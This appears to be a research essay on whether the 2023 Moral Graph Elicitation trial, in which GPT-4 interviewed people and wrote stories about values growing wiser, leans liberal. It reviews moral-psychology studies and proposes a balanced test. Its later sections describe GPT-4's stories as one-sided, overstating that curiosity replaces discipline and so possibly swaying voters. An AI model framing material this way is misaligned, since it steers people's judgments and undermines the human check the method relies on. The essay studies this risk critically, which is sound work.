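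Surveys like these can't fully settle the causal order. The questionnaire measures some foundations poorly, which tends to make a cause look weaker than it is, and a third factor could shape both. *Moral "foundations" as the product of motivated social cognition* (Strupp-Levitsky, Noorbaloochi and colleagues, 2020) linked the binding foundations to needs to reduce uncertainty and threat, much as the research on authoritarianism did.

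A partisan difference could appear in a crowd's ratings whatever caused it. If Republicans learned to value authority from their party, their votes in the trial would still count as their own. But whether the party or the value came first affects how long the difference is likely to last. Values learned from a party can change when its leaders or enemies change, and Republicans who distrust federal agencies or universities may already be less attached to authority than they were in 2009. In that case, a moral graph would reflect the politics of the year in which people voted.

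### Black Americans, believers and the meaning of the questions

A comparison between two groups is fair only if the questions mean the same thing to both, a condition psychologists call measurement invariance. Someone who believes in God may take a question about purity to be about holiness, while an atheist may think of hygiene or food. The same score would then reflect two different attitudes.

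Graham and colleagues found that people in the United States, the United Kingdom and elsewhere used the relevance questions in similar ways. Castilla-Estévez cites later work within the United States which found that the questionnaire worked differently across races, and that the purity questions worked differently for religious and non-religious people. Part of the gap between liberals and conservatives on purity, the widest for any foundation in the national survey, may therefore come from comparing many churchgoers with many people who never go to church.

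The association between the moral foundations and politics also varies by race. *Remapping the foundations of morality* reports that a meta-analysis by Kivikangas and colleagues found correlations close to zero in Black samples. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Kivikangas adds that Black and Hispanic liberals and conservatives who weren't invested in politics did not differ on the foundations at all. In general, liberals and conservatives who were less interested in politics were more alike.

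The researchers matched the trial's sample to the population, so it presumably included many people with little interest in politics. Black Americans mostly vote for Democrats, and Black Democrats who value church, elders and discipline make the Democratic average less liberal than the questionnaires suggest. The gap between the parties in the trial was therefore probably smaller than nearly all the figures from the websites. An upgrade away from authority is also not simply a defeat for Republicans, since many of the people who would mind may be Democrats.

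### What each side expects of the other

Americans on both sides believe the gap is much wider than it is. In the stereotype study, Graham and colleagues analysed further answers from the 2,212 participants who had judged the moral statements in 2009. Besides answering for themselves, they had filled in parts of the questionnaire as they thought a typical liberal or a typical conservative would.

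Participants correctly predicted the direction of the difference on every foundation but overestimated its size. On a scale from 0 to 5, they predicted an average difference of 1.41 points between the typical liberal and the typical conservative, when the real difference was 0.57. Even people who called themselves strongly liberal and strongly conservative differed by only 0.98 points.

Participants were most wrong about how much conservatives care about harm and fairness. They expected a typical conservative to score 2.46 on the relevance of harm, but conservatives actually scored 3.43, much closer to the liberals' 4.00. Liberals underestimated conservatives' concern for harm and fairness by almost a full standard deviation, moderates by about half of one, and conservatives by about a third. Conservatives also overestimated how much other conservatives valued loyalty, authority and purity.

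Liberals were the least accurate about both sides. They even underestimated how much other liberals valued the binding foundations, by 0.62 standard deviations. Graham and colleagues suggest that people who don't see respect for authority as a moral concern may conclude that those who defend it lack compassion. They also suggest that conservatives who visit a university's research website may simply know more liberals than most conservatives do. The participants weren't a representative sample, but the overall exaggeration remained when the researchers compared the predictions with the national survey.

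Sorting the trial's upgrades into liberal and conservative ones relies on impressions like these. Someone who hears that a crowd rated curiosity wiser than discipline may picture a stern Republican father being overruled. But Republican fathers probably care about their sons' happiness nearly as much as Democratic fathers do, and Democratic fathers probably want more respect from their children than other Democrats would guess. The stereotype study is a good reason to expect liberals and conservatives to agree more in their votes than the content of the cards suggests.

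The difference is real, though beliefs about it are exaggerated. In the same study, conservatives agreed with statements about authority and purity more than liberals did, by over a point on the same scale.

### Whether the gap is wide enough

Across samples, countries and questionnaires, conservatives on average give more weight than liberals to authority and purity, and liberals put loyalty, authority and purity below care and fairness. Conservatives also give more weight to loyalty, but the evidence for that difference is weaker. The differences shrink but don't disappear in the experiments with neutral targets. Still, liberals value authority to some extent, conservatives care a good deal about harm, and the two sides rank most specific wrongs similarly, so the claim that liberals have a two-part morality and conservatives a five-part one is too strong.

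The difference between liberals and conservatives is large enough to matter when a crowd compares authority with care. Most liberals would probably favor care, while conservatives, who weigh the two about equally, would probably be split. That could tip a close vote, but it wouldn't put the parties on opposite sides, which fits the trial's finding that voters rarely disagreed about which value was wiser.

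The liberal-tilt argument explains the researchers' published upgrades less well, because curiosity, personal growth and critical thinking aren't forms of care or fairness. They are closer to what the psychologist Shalom Schwartz calls self-direction, one of the 21 values in Jung and Clifford's survey. People who endorsed self-direction rated its connection to their beliefs about right and wrong at only 3.46 on average. Conformity, measured partly by questions about obedience and respect for parents, scored 4.02, about as high as concern for the welfare of all people.

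If participants in the trial had favoured whichever value felt more moral, obedience should often have beaten curiosity. They must have had something else in mind when they judged that a person had become wiser, and a moral foundations questionnaire doesn't measure it.

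## Whether liberals and conservatives see growth in the same changes

People can think someone grew by adopting a value that they themselves don't hold. An atheist may believe an old friend became wiser when he joined a church and stopped drinking, yet not want to join one himself. Even a devout woman may think a neighbour who took up religion to please his in-laws has learned nothing. So questionnaires about loyalty or authority may not reliably predict how people would vote on a value upgrade.

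Klingefjord and colleagues report that participants in the 2023 trial could follow and endorse the moral reasoning in a transition story without having lived through the change. Psychologists have studied a similar judgment in research on the "true self".

### The true self in other people's changes

In 2014, George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe published three experiments on how people explain a change in someone's character. They suspected that people see a person's true self, the most essential part of them, mainly in changes they approve of. If so, people would think a man becomes his true self when he gives up alcohol and loses it when he takes to drinking.

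In the first experiment, 130 people read short descriptions of someone who had changed for the better, for the worse, or in a morally neutral way, such as switching from one kind of computer to another. They decided whether each change came from the person's true self, from a "surface self" of things learned from society or other people, or from neither. They said that more of the good changes than the bad ones came from the true self.

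In the second experiment, 201 participants who identified as liberal or conservative judged eight changes in a person's life. In the four changes that the researchers classed as conservative, a person went from homosexuality to heterosexuality, from being unpatriotic to patriotic, from atheism to religion, or from promiscuity to monogamy. In the four liberal ones, a person stopped denying global warming and supported the environment, went from sexist to egalitarian, went from greedy to generous, or stopped vandalizing abortion clinics. Participants rated how far they agreed that something deep within the person had always been calling them to the new way of life. Each side was slightly more inclined to see the true self in changes toward its own values. The match between a participant's politics and the direction of the change accounted for about 4% of the variation that other factors in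 the analysis left unexplained.

Lee and Feldman's *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (2025) repeated the first two experiments of the 2014 paper with 803 Americans. It was a registered report, a format in which reviewers assess the plan before the researchers have any results. The editorial decision to accept it, Chambers's *Successfully replicating positive evaluations of our "true selves"* (2025), confirms that Lee and Feldman had none of the data when the reviewers approved the plan, so they couldn't adjust their hypotheses to fit the answers. Their study is the only replication of the 2014 paper listed in FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self*, an entry in an online atlas of replications.

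The result of the first experiment replicated, but the effect was smaller than in 2014. On average, participants attributed 2.72 of the four good changes they read about to the true self, compared with 2.14 of the four bad ones and 1.46 of the four neutral ones. For example, 65% attributed the change to the true self when someone overcame alcoholism, compared with 35% when someone became an alcoholic.

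### Eight changes judged from both sides

The political result was much stronger than in the original study. The match between participants' politics and the direction of the change accounted for 35% of the otherwise unexplained variation. The table shows average ratings on a nine-point scale. Higher numbers mean stronger agreement that the person's true self had emerged.

| Participants | Changes toward liberal values | Changes toward conservative values |
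|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| 160 independents | 5.75 | 5.64 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

The effect was probably larger partly because Lee and Feldman let people call themselves independent, whereas the 2014 participants had to choose between liberal and conservative. The independents hardly distinguished between the two kinds of change, so leaving them out of the comparison makes the other two groups look further apart. American politics may also have become more divided by 2022, when Lee and Feldman collected their data.

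Conservatives rated the liberal changes 0.54 points lower than liberals did (about 0.4 standard deviations), while liberals rated the conservative changes 1.74 points lower than conservatives did (about 1.2 standard deviations). The same asymmetry appears when people place themselves on a seven-point political scale. From extremely conservative to extremely liberal participants, ratings of the liberal changes rose only from 5.54 to 6.22, while ratings of the conservative changes fell from 7.03 to 4.34.

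If votes about wisdom follow this pattern, the moral graph could lean liberal even if Republicans agreed with the upgrades in it. Both parties would accept most upgrades toward liberal values, but many Democrats would reject upgrades toward conservative ones. The upgrades that passed would show agreement between the parties and hide the tilt, which would come from the absence of conservative upgrades that Republicans would have accepted.

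However, the choice of stories probably explains much of the lopsidedness. Nearly everyone considers sexism, greed and vandalism faults, so a conservative can welcome their end without becoming more liberal. An opponent of abortion may be especially glad when a fellow opponent stops vandalizing clinics. But most liberals don't think being gay or an atheist is a fault, so they would see nothing for those two conservative changes to correct. A fairer set would have included conservative changes that started from equally unattractive behavior, such as ignoring ageing parents or sneering at veterans.

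Conservatives also gave higher ratings overall, averaging 6.10 across all eight changes compared with 5.50 for liberals. After accounting for this, the two sides favored their own values about equally. Liberals rated changes toward their own values 1.22 points higher than the other changes, and conservatives rated theirs 1.06 points higher. The raw gap looks one-sided largely because conservatives were more willing to see a true self in any change.

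A greater readiness to say yes would still matter in a vote, since a voter who has it will let through upgrades that a more sceptical voter would stop. Republicans were the more enthusiastic party in the trial's follow-up survey. That is compatible with a greater readiness to say yes, but it is weak evidence of it, because someone can be enthusiastic about taking part in a study without being quick to see growth in a stranger.

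### From the true self to wisdom

In both kinds of experiment, people read about somebody else who changes, and they judge the change instead of reporting which value they prefer. The judgments can also be similar. According to Klingefjord and colleagues, one of the two main ways a value can be wiser is by clarifying what was really important about the old one. A voter who accepts that curiosity clarifies discipline has to believe that the person who valued discipline was really after something that curiosity provides, which is very close to believing that the new value was inside the person all along.

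Newman, Bloom and Knobe's work suggests how partisanship could enter at that point. People who assume that everyone, deep down, wants what they want will readily believe that a stranger's old value was a clumsy attempt at their own, and will find the reverse contrived. A liberal may think that a strict father really wants a happy child, while a conservative may think that a permissive father really wants a child who can cope without him. Each could sincerely believe this and regard the change the other favors as a loss.

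The other main way of becoming wiser is to balance a value against other important ones, which is less like discovering a true self. Someone who knows when to put honesty before tact may have learned it from other people rather than found it within themselves.

In the first experiment, the answer options treated anything learned from society or other people as part of the surface self. But people often gain wisdom by learning from others, and in a conservative view of maturity this is a large part of growing up. So a question about what was always deep within a person is a poor measure of whether someone thinks a young man became wiser by listening to his elders.

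People also sometimes see the true self in a change for the worse. In Lee and Feldman's study, 59% of participants attributed a boss's change for the worse to the boss's true self, though few of them would have said that the boss had become wiser. Only 44% attributed a change for the better to the true self, perhaps because they suspected an outside cause, such as a training course. For romantic partners, the figures were 68% for the bad change and 63% for the good one, a difference that could be due to chance.

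Beliefs about human nature affect the answers too. A liberal who thinks that people are born gay will deny that a gay man's true self was heterosexual, whatever they think of either way of life. A Christian who believes that God calls everyone will say that an atheist who converts was always being called from deep within. These beliefs differ by party, so they widen the gap in ratings without showing that the two sides have different ideas of improvement. In the second experiment, Lee and Feldman did not ask whether the political changes were morally good.

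Finally, the descriptions gave no reason for the change. Some of Lee and Feldman's participants complained that they couldn't judge a person's true self without knowing the motive, and people may have relied on their own politics instead. A transition story explains what the person came to understand, which gives a voter from the other party something to agree with, although good writing can also sway voters. The changes in the experiment were also mostly in political position or identity, which the trial's interviews were meant to get beneath.

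For these reasons, the second experiment probably overstates how far Republicans and Democrats would disagree about a typical upgrade in the trial. It is still the best evidence here that politics affects how people interpret a stranger's change, rather than which values they endorse. Lee and Feldman asked about politics only after participants had judged all the changes, so having just declared a side can't have influenced those judgments.

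Lee and Feldman also asked how well each change fitted with social norms. People saw slightly more of the true self in changes they considered normal, with correlations of .21 for the liberal changes and .16 for the conservative ones. If judgments of wisdom work similarly, a crowd will rate values as slightly wiser when its members currently consider them normal, which could favour liberals or conservatives depending on the subject and the decade.

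### What the trial's own votes could show

A breakdown of the trial's votes by party would be better evidence than an analogy with the true self, but the Meaning Alignment Institute's report doesn't include one. Klingefjord and colleagues define the moral graph to include the users whose judgments make up its edges. The institute's public repository has an export of the graph and details of how the votes are combined, and OpenAI has shared the code from all the projects in its grant programme.

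Even from a complete count, we could learn little about any single upgrade, because so few people voted on each one. The trial had at most 1,500 votes across 71 candidate edges, or about 21 per edge. If a third of the voters were Republicans, each edge had about 7 Republican votes.

Seven votes are too few to tell agreement from disagreement. If Republicans were evenly divided over whether someone who moves from discipline to curiosity has become wiser, five or more of the seven would say yes 23% of the time, which would look like solid support. If 70% of Republicans saw growth, three or fewer of the seven would say yes 13% of the time.

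A researcher needs about 93 voters from each party to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% approval in one party and 50% in the other, at the usual 5% significance threshold. The trial had fewer than a tenth as many Republicans per edge. Reaching 93 Republicans on each of the 71 edges would take about 6,600 participants, if a third were Republican and each voted on three stories.

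Searching the 71 edges for the biggest party differences wouldn't solve the problem. Even if Republicans and Democrats agreed perfectly, about three or four edges would show a "significant" difference by chance at a 5% threshold. An analyst could then argue for either a tilt or agreement by choosing which edges to publish.

Pooling votes across edges is more promising. Suppose raters sorted the upgrades by content and found that half led away from the binding foundations and half toward them. If Republicans and Democrats each cast a third of the votes, each party would have cast about 250 votes on each kind of upgrade. With average approval around two thirds, that is enough to detect a gap of about 12 percentage points between the parties on either kind.

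However, Republicans might approve more of everything, as conservatives did in Lee and Feldman's experiment, so the analyst would need to check whether the party gap differed between the two kinds of upgrade. That difference would have to be about 17 points to be detectable, and probably a little more because each person's three votes aren't independent. The existing data could reveal a strong average tilt but could easily miss a moderate one.

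A larger sample alone wouldn't make the comparison fair, because participants saw stories close to their own value. For example, if a Republican mother believes that children should obey their parents and her card is about respect, the software will tend to show her stories about respect. The Republicans who vote on discipline and curiosity will more often be people who were already talking about motivation. They are probably easier to persuade that curiosity is the better source of motivation, so we couldn't infer her view from their approval.

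The bias could also be in the opposite direction. People whose own value resembles the one being replaced may know best what it is good for, and so resist replacing it with a wiser one.

Klingefjord and colleagues offer more evidence that Republicans and Democrats didn't have opposite ideas of growth. They found only one small loop in the graph, a chain of upgrades that leads back to where it began. If the parties had opposite ideas of growth and each dominated the vote on different edges, more loops might have appeared.

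But the graph had little room for loops. Connecting 85 values takes at least 84 edges, so if the values are all connected, a graph with 100 edges has only 16 to spare for closing a circle. A circle is a loop only if all its edges point the same way around, which would happen one time in four for a triangle with random directions. The near absence of loops fits with agreement between the parties, but would also be unsurprising if they disagreed moderately.

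### A test that could separate the three views

A better test could use cards from the trial, so participants wouldn't need to be interviewed. Researchers would have everyone judge the same dozen or so pairs of values, instead of letting people choose a scenario and matching stories to their values. They would recruit equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, with enough Black and Hispanic participants and enough churchgoers in each party to avoid comparing white secular Democrats with white religious Republicans.

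Before the test, raters would score how strongly each card draws on each of the five foundations, and on self-direction and conformity, which the foundations leave out. Half the raters should be liberals and half conservatives, and none should know how anyone voted. If conservative raters see nothing liberal in the curiosity card, part of the case for a liberal tilt is in doubt regardless of how people vote.

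Participants would also answer a moral foundations questionnaire, preferably at least a week earlier. In comments that appear with Chambers's decision, one of Lee and Feldman's reviewers warned that people who have just stated their politics may try to give answers consistent with them. Questions about authority could have the same effect on someone about to read a story about discipline.

The most important change is to show every story in both directions. Half the participants would read about the person who gives up rigid routines and discovers astronomy. The other half would read about someone who chases each new enthusiasm, leaves six projects unfinished, and learns from an old music teacher to practise scales even when it's boring. The two stories should be equally long and well written, and give equally good reasons for the change. Participants would say whether the person had become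 wiser, become less wise, or merely turned to a different concern, with the option to answer "unsure". In a separate question, they would say which value they would rather live by.

This test could be smaller than the original trial. If everyone read one version of each of 12 pairs, 186 Republicans and 186 Democrats would provide 93 votes per party on every version. The number of stories and the expense don't look like serious obstacles, since Lee and Feldman's participants each judged 20 changes and the whole study of 803 people cost about $1,525. Detecting a smaller gap on a single story, such as 60% approval against 50%, would require nearly 390 voters from each party per version, or about 1,550 people in total.

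The three views predict different results for a pair such as discipline and curiosity:

| View | Discipline to curiosity | Curiosity to discipline |
|---|---|---|
| The parties converge | Republicans and Democrats approve at similar rates | Republicans and Democrats approve at similar rates |
| The result leans liberal | Democrats mostly approve; Republicans may approve less, or nearly as much | Republicans approve much more than Democrats |
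| The direction is real development | People who understand both values approve, whatever their party | People who understand both values mostly don't approve |

The second column is the harder test for the convergence view. Lee and Feldman's conservatives were fairly receptive to the liberal changes, so similar approval of the astronomer's move to curiosity wouldn't rule out a tilt. If most Republicans saw growth in the music student but Democrats didn't, the two parties would have different ideas of maturity despite agreeing about the astronomer.

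If moral foundations cause the party gap, people's votes should also track their questionnaire scores. A Democrat who gives authority a lot of weight should vote more like a Republican, and a libertarian Republican more like a Democrat. A party gap that remained among people with the same scores would point to another cause, such as self-direction or party loyalty. The separate question about which value people would rather live by would help test whether wisdom ratings differ from preferences. If hardly anyone sees growth toward a value they wouldn't choose for themselves, the ratings mostly reflect preferences.

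A party gap alone can't show whether a change in values is real development, so researchers could also ask participants to explain each value in terms that people who hold it would accept, and have those people grade the answers. If Republicans who explain both values well vote like Democrats who do the same, the disagreement among other participants may come from misunderstanding. If the two groups understand both values equally well and still vote differently, they more likely have different ideals. If Democrats approve of the move from discipline to curiosity but can't explain why anyone values discipline, their approval is weak evidence of moral progress.

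Alternatively, most people in both parties might say yes to both versions, seeing growth in both the astronomer and the music student. Each story gives a sympathetic account of someone who learned something. The direction of an edge would then depend mainly on which story GPT-4 had written, rather than on the voters' politics.

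## Whether the interview and the stories push people in one direction

In the 2023 trial, GPT-4 interviewed the participants, chose which values to compare, named the contexts and wrote the stories. The moral graph could therefore lean liberal because of the procedure, even if Republicans and Democrats agree on what it means to grow wiser. The interview might prime people to favour care and fairness, or the stories might persuade voters of both parties to reach the same conclusion. Either way, both parties would agree with the result, so counting votes by party wouldn't reveal the problem.

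### Asking for the good behind a rule

When a participant answers with a rule, the chatbot can ask what good thing the rule is meant to enable. A father who says children should obey their parents then has to name something more general, such as safety or a happy home. Some psychologists think thinking more generally in this way moves people toward care and fairness, whatever their politics.

Their idea draws on construal level theory, which holds that people can think of the same action abstractly or concretely. *Construal Level Theory and Moral Judgments* (Mårtensson, 2017) gives the example of going on Facebook, which someone can think of as skimming the news feed or, more abstractly, as keeping in touch with friends. According to the theory, thinking abstractly directs people's attention to what matters to them across many situations.

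Napier and Luguri (2013), in *Moral Mind-Sets*, gave participants a task that encouraged either abstract or concrete thinking, then a questionnaire on the moral foundations. The abstract group gave more weight to care and fairness, and less to loyalty, authority and purity, than the concrete group. The difference between the groups was the same size among liberals as among conservatives. Since liberals already favoured care and fairness, abstract thinking made conservatives look "more like liberals", a phrase from the study that Dolan (2014) quotes in *Abstract thinking increases focus on harm and fairness*.

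The study had no neutral group, as Yilmaz and Saribay (2017) point out in *Activating analytic thinking enhances the value given to individualizing moral foundations*. The difference could therefore have come from the concrete task pushing people toward loyalty and authority. More seriously, the result didn't replicate. In *Does an Abstract Mind-Set Increase the Internal Consistency of Moral Attitudes*, Alper and Yilmaz (2020) report two preregistered studies with 694 American and Turkish participants. They found neither the rise in care and fairness nor the fall in the binding foundations.

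*Measure Comparison*, a 2019 conference poster by Peters and Lair, adds a small piece of evidence for this. Partisan attitudes predicted people's answers to the standard moral foundations questionnaire, but whether they were thinking abstractly or concretely did not. On a different questionnaire, only liberals who were thinking concretely put the individualizing foundations above the binding ones, which is hard to reconcile with Napier and Luguri's result.

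The theory doesn't clearly predict a liberal shift. Of the 24 articles in Mårtensson's review, 13 linked abstract thinking or psychological distance to stronger moral judgments or more moral behaviour. If abstraction strengthens whatever principles people already hold, a conservative who thinks more abstractly about a rule on obedience could become more committed to authority.

The interview questions are fairly concrete. In the published conversation about abortion, the chatbot asked for a personal story, then a difficult decision, then what stood out in the participant's memory. It never asked what the rule against killing was for. The conversation led to a card about religious adherence. The most abstract step came later, when GPT-4 worked out what two values were "really about" to write a story. Voters read the result of that reasoning without having to do it themselves.

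Asking people what good lies behind a rule may introduce another bias, which doesn't depend on abstraction. A mother who believes that honouring one's parents is good in itself has no further good to name, but she may suggest harmony at home to be polite. Once harmony is on her card, a story can offer a better way to achieve it than honouring one's parents.

The chatbot's paraphrases could also shift the meaning of what people said. The participant in the abortion interview said they had matured in their faith and changed their mind about being pro-choice. GPT-4 replied that they seemed to value "the process of maturation and reflection" and how it can change a person's perspective. But the participant had described giving up a view they now thought was wrong, and had said nothing about valuing changes of perspective in general. Later, the chatbot asked whether the things they attended to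 "open up new possibilities", and they said yes, if they remembered to look to the Bible.

People high in openness, a personality trait more common among liberals, tend to talk about reflection and new possibilities. This participant steered the conversation back to scripture, and neither phrase appeared on the card, but someone less sure of their views might have accepted the paraphrase. We can't tell from one transcript how often this happened.

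### Thinking harder

The interview may also make people think more carefully than they would in a survey. In two experiments in Turkey, Yilmaz and Saribay tested whether careful thinking changes people's moral priorities. The first used three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some of the 396 participants did the puzzles before the moral foundations questionnaire, and the others did them afterwards.

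In the second experiment, 52 of 103 university students received ten minutes of training in which the researchers explained the answers to such puzzles. The other 51 tried the puzzles without explanation. The table shows average scores on the six-point questionnaire.

| Experiment | Group | Care and fairness | Loyalty, authority and purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Puzzles before the questionnaire | 3.94 | 3.31 |
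| First | Puzzles after the questionnaire | 3.70 | 3.29 |
| Second | Training | 4.78 | 3.19 |
| Second | No training | 4.46 | 3.13 |

Care and fairness rose by 0.33 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.51 in the second, on both the left and the right. The researchers had also expected the binding foundations to fall, but these hardly changed. Still, a rise in care alone could change a person's choice between care and authority. Measured in points, the rises were 0.24 and 0.32, almost as large as the gaps between American liberals and conservatives on care and fairness in the national survey, although the two questionnaires weren't identical.

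Yilmaz and Saribay suggest that careful thought could help reconcile the two sides, since both already value care and fairness. Someone who sees the liberal direction as real moral development would welcome the result, because it suggests that people favour these values more when they think better. But solving a puzzle about a baseball bat is very different from reflecting on how to raise a son. The researchers also found that, in the group that did the puzzles last, people who solved more of them didn't score differently on the moral foundations. If careful thinking leads to care and fairness, people who are naturally good at it should presumably value them more.

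*Liberals Think More Analytically (More 'Weird') than Conservatives* (Talhelm, Haidt and colleagues, 2015) reports a larger American and Chinese project linking thinking style to political opinion, with five studies and more than 3,000 participants. One test asked people which two of three things belong together, such as a scarf, a mitten and a hand. Analytic thinkers tend to pair the scarf with the mitten because both are winter clothing, while holistic thinkers tend to pair the mitten with the hand that wears it. Liberals chose the analytic pairs more often.

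In two of the studies, a short training in analytic thinking made people's opinions on welfare more liberal, and training in holistic thinking made them more conservative. This is better evidence that thinking style affects political opinions than the correlation between the two. However, Talhelm explains in *Liberals are WEIRDer than Conservatives* that the participants formed their opinions after reading about a policy. The trial's interviews were meant to get away from policy. It is also unclear which kind of thinking the interview encourages, though asking someone to recall a decision and the people it affected seems closer to holistic thinking, such as grouping a mitten with a hand.

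*The role of cognitive resources in determining our moral intuitions* (Wright and Baril, 2011) reports another experiment, which points in the opposite direction. When people were tired or distracted to leave them less attention for moral judgments, conservatives gave loyalty, authority and purity less priority and became more like liberals. If that result were right, conservatives would need mental effort to maintain their concern for these binding foundations, and a careful interview should bring them out more strongly.

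This finding probably isn't right. Yilmaz and Saribay note that two later studies failed to reproduce it, and that another found people under mental load valued both care and authority more. They suspect that distracted people agree with more statements, which raises their scores because agreement always counts toward a moral foundation on this questionnaire.

*Are We at All Liberal at Heart?* (2021), by Yılmaz, İşler and Doğruyol, is the largest test, with two preregistered experiments and 3,275 participants. The researchers put people under time pressure to make them answer by intuition. The pressure worked as intended but had no effect on how strongly people endorsed the moral foundations. Because people may have stock answers to familiar survey questions, the second experiment added short scenes of wrongdoing, but the pressure again had no effect. Together, the two experiments provided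 strong evidence that intuitive thinking makes no difference.

The null result under time pressure makes the earlier Turkish experiments less convincing, though it doesn't directly refute them, because time pressure isn't the exact opposite of analytic training. If making people think harder raises their concern for care and fairness, then denying them time to think should lower it, unless they weren't already thinking carefully. The null result also comes from more than six times as many people, and one of the researchers had worked on the experiments that found an effect. Fifteen minutes with a chatbot therefore seems unlikely to turn conservatives into liberals just by making them think.

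### The case for curiosity

The transition stories are more worrying because Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 write each one to imply that a particular change in values was a gain in wisdom. None of the prompts behind the published example included a question about what the person had lost or when the old value might still be needed.

GPT-4's intermediate answers, which voters never saw, were more cautious than the story it produced from them. One answer described curiosity as a stronger source of achievement than "discipline alone", which suggests that a person might want both. Another said that inspiring examples could be found in curiosity as well as in discipline. But in the story, the narrator says there was "no need for discipline or force". This turns a modest claim that curiosity helps into a claim that it can replace discipline, and makes discipline sound like coercion.

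The narrator's experience is also lopsided. The discipline card lists the sense of achievement from disciplined actions, but the narrator never seems to feel it. They get only routines, exhaustion and a lack of inspiration from discipline, while curiosity brings a friend, shining eyes and hours of happy research, with none of its usual drawbacks, such as an unfinished project or a missed deadline. The narrator concludes that curiosity can lead to achievement, although so far they have only read about astronomy.

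The same material can support the opposite conclusion:

> I used to believe curiosity was the key to success, but I dropped every new interest as soon as it got difficult. After two years I had a telescope, a guitar and a half-finished novel. Then a friend persuaded me to practise the guitar for half an hour every evening, whether I felt like it or not, and by spring I could play the songs that had made me want to learn.

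This story also meets the researchers' definition of a gain in wisdom. Both values are about achievement, and the narrator learns that discipline serves it better. Curiosity is still in the story as the reason for buying the guitar, but the narrator no longer relies on it to get anything done. The story is just as unfair to curiosity as GPT-4's story was to discipline.

The context also helped GPT-4's version. A language model had turned the parent's question about behaviour into the context "When motivation is an issue", which implies that the boy refused because he wasn't interested. With the context "When a child ignores a reasonable request", the story about astronomy would have seemed irrelevant.

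Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge the danger in a paragraph on model bias, writing that "more work is needed to determine the degree to which participants can be swayed" by a convincing story. Participants could say that the narrator had not become wiser, so the stories didn't force them to agree. Disputes over direction were rare, but that is less reassuring once one has read the example. Voters may have agreed because the change was wise, or because a fluent story gave them one side of the argument.

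The researchers suggest replacing the generated stories with real ones from participants' conversations. GPT-4 would then no longer determine the direction of change, and the stories might include changes it would be less likely to generate. The participant in the abortion interview already describes one such change, maturing in their faith. But real stories are also biased, because people tend to describe their most recent change as growth.

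Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a future superintelligent AI could propose new values and that people could check its reasoning. They take participants' judgments of the stories as a sign that this could work. But if participants would have approved the reverse story just as readily, their judgments were not much of a check.

### The politics of the storyteller

If a story could go either way, its direction depends on the author, and many language models have leaned left on political questions. David Rozado gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 conversational models, including GPT-4, and reported in 2024 that most scored left of centre. Models that had not yet been trained to hold conversations scored closer to the centre, which suggests that much of the lean came from that training, although these models' answers were often incoherent.

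Such tests make a model choose between fixed answers, which ordinary users rarely ask of it. In 2025, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall instead asked about 10,000 Americans to judge answers that 24 models had written to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Both Republicans and Democrats saw a slant, though Republicans saw a stronger one. Prompting the models to be neutral made their answers seem less slanted.

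Developers' own measurements from later that year are more favourable. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 showed about 30% less political bias than earlier models in a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics. It estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use showed any sign of bias. But among emotionally charged prompts, strongly liberal ones reduced the models' objectivity more than strongly conservative ones did.

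In November 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a test of whether models treat pairs of opposing political requests alike, such as arguing for a policy in one conversation and against it in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94% of the pairs, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic used language models to grade the answers, so the test could miss a slant that the graders shared.

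These figures suggest that a newer model might write fairer stories than the GPT-4 of 2023. But the figures concern openly political requests, and the astronomy story mentions no party, policy or public controversy. A model could pass a political bias test by describing both sides of the abortion debate fairly and still, when asked to write about someone growing wiser, usually have that person discover a passion instead of learning to keep a promise.

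Even if GPT-4 had such a tendency, it might have little to do with politics. Stories about people who exhaust themselves and then find what they love are common in self-help books and graduation speeches, so a language model's training data will include many of them. The result could still favour liberals, because openness and self-direction appeal to them more. This is conjecture, since the published example is a single story.

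### When people deliberate with each other

Klingefjord and colleagues compare the stories to deliberative democracy, in which citizens hear arguments and learn from each other before they decide. In their survey, 70.3% of participants said they had learned something about other people's values. If ordinary deliberation also moves people in a liberal direction, a liberal lean in the moral graph might come from deliberation itself, and less of the lean would be due to GPT-4.

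The best comparison is the deliberative poll, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin. A random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups and questions experts. The participants then retake the survey, so the organisers can see how opinions have changed.

In 2010, John Gastil, Chiara Bacci and Michael Dollinger tested whether deliberation is neutral by examining how opinions changed across a number of these polls. They found a general movement toward more cosmopolitan, egalitarian and collectivist views. In American politics, cosmopolitan and egalitarian views are associated more with the left than the right, as is collectivism when it means support for collective solutions to economic problems. However, collectivism doesn't fit well with the trial's upgrades, since curiosity, personal conscience and thinking for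 oneself are all rather individualistic.

A shift in one political direction shows that balanced materials and human discussion don't guarantee equal movement to the left and right. It doesn't prove that the procedure is biased, because people may have learned facts that supported one side or become more sympathetic to others after meeting them.

America in One Room, a deliberative poll held near Dallas in September 2019, moved opinion more evenly in both directions. More than 500 registered voters spent a long weekend discussing immigration, the economy, health care, foreign policy and the environment. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. Democrats became more sceptical of expensive programmes, with support falling from 83% to 59% for a $15 federal minimum wage and from 62% to 21% for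 giving every newborn a government savings bond.

Here each party gave up some of its positions after hearing objections. This is evidence that deliberation can move both sides, at least on policy. We can't tell from this whether they would also revise their ideas of maturity, which people may hold more deeply and discuss less often.

The difference from the trial that matters most for the stories is that the event's participants also read arguments for and against each proposal, and could hear a member of the other party defend the position they disliked. A voter in Moral Graph Elicitation reads about one person who has already changed their mind. Nobody in the story defends discipline, and the friend only talks about astronomy. The closest equivalent would be a deliberative poll whose briefing materials gave only the case in favour of each proposal.

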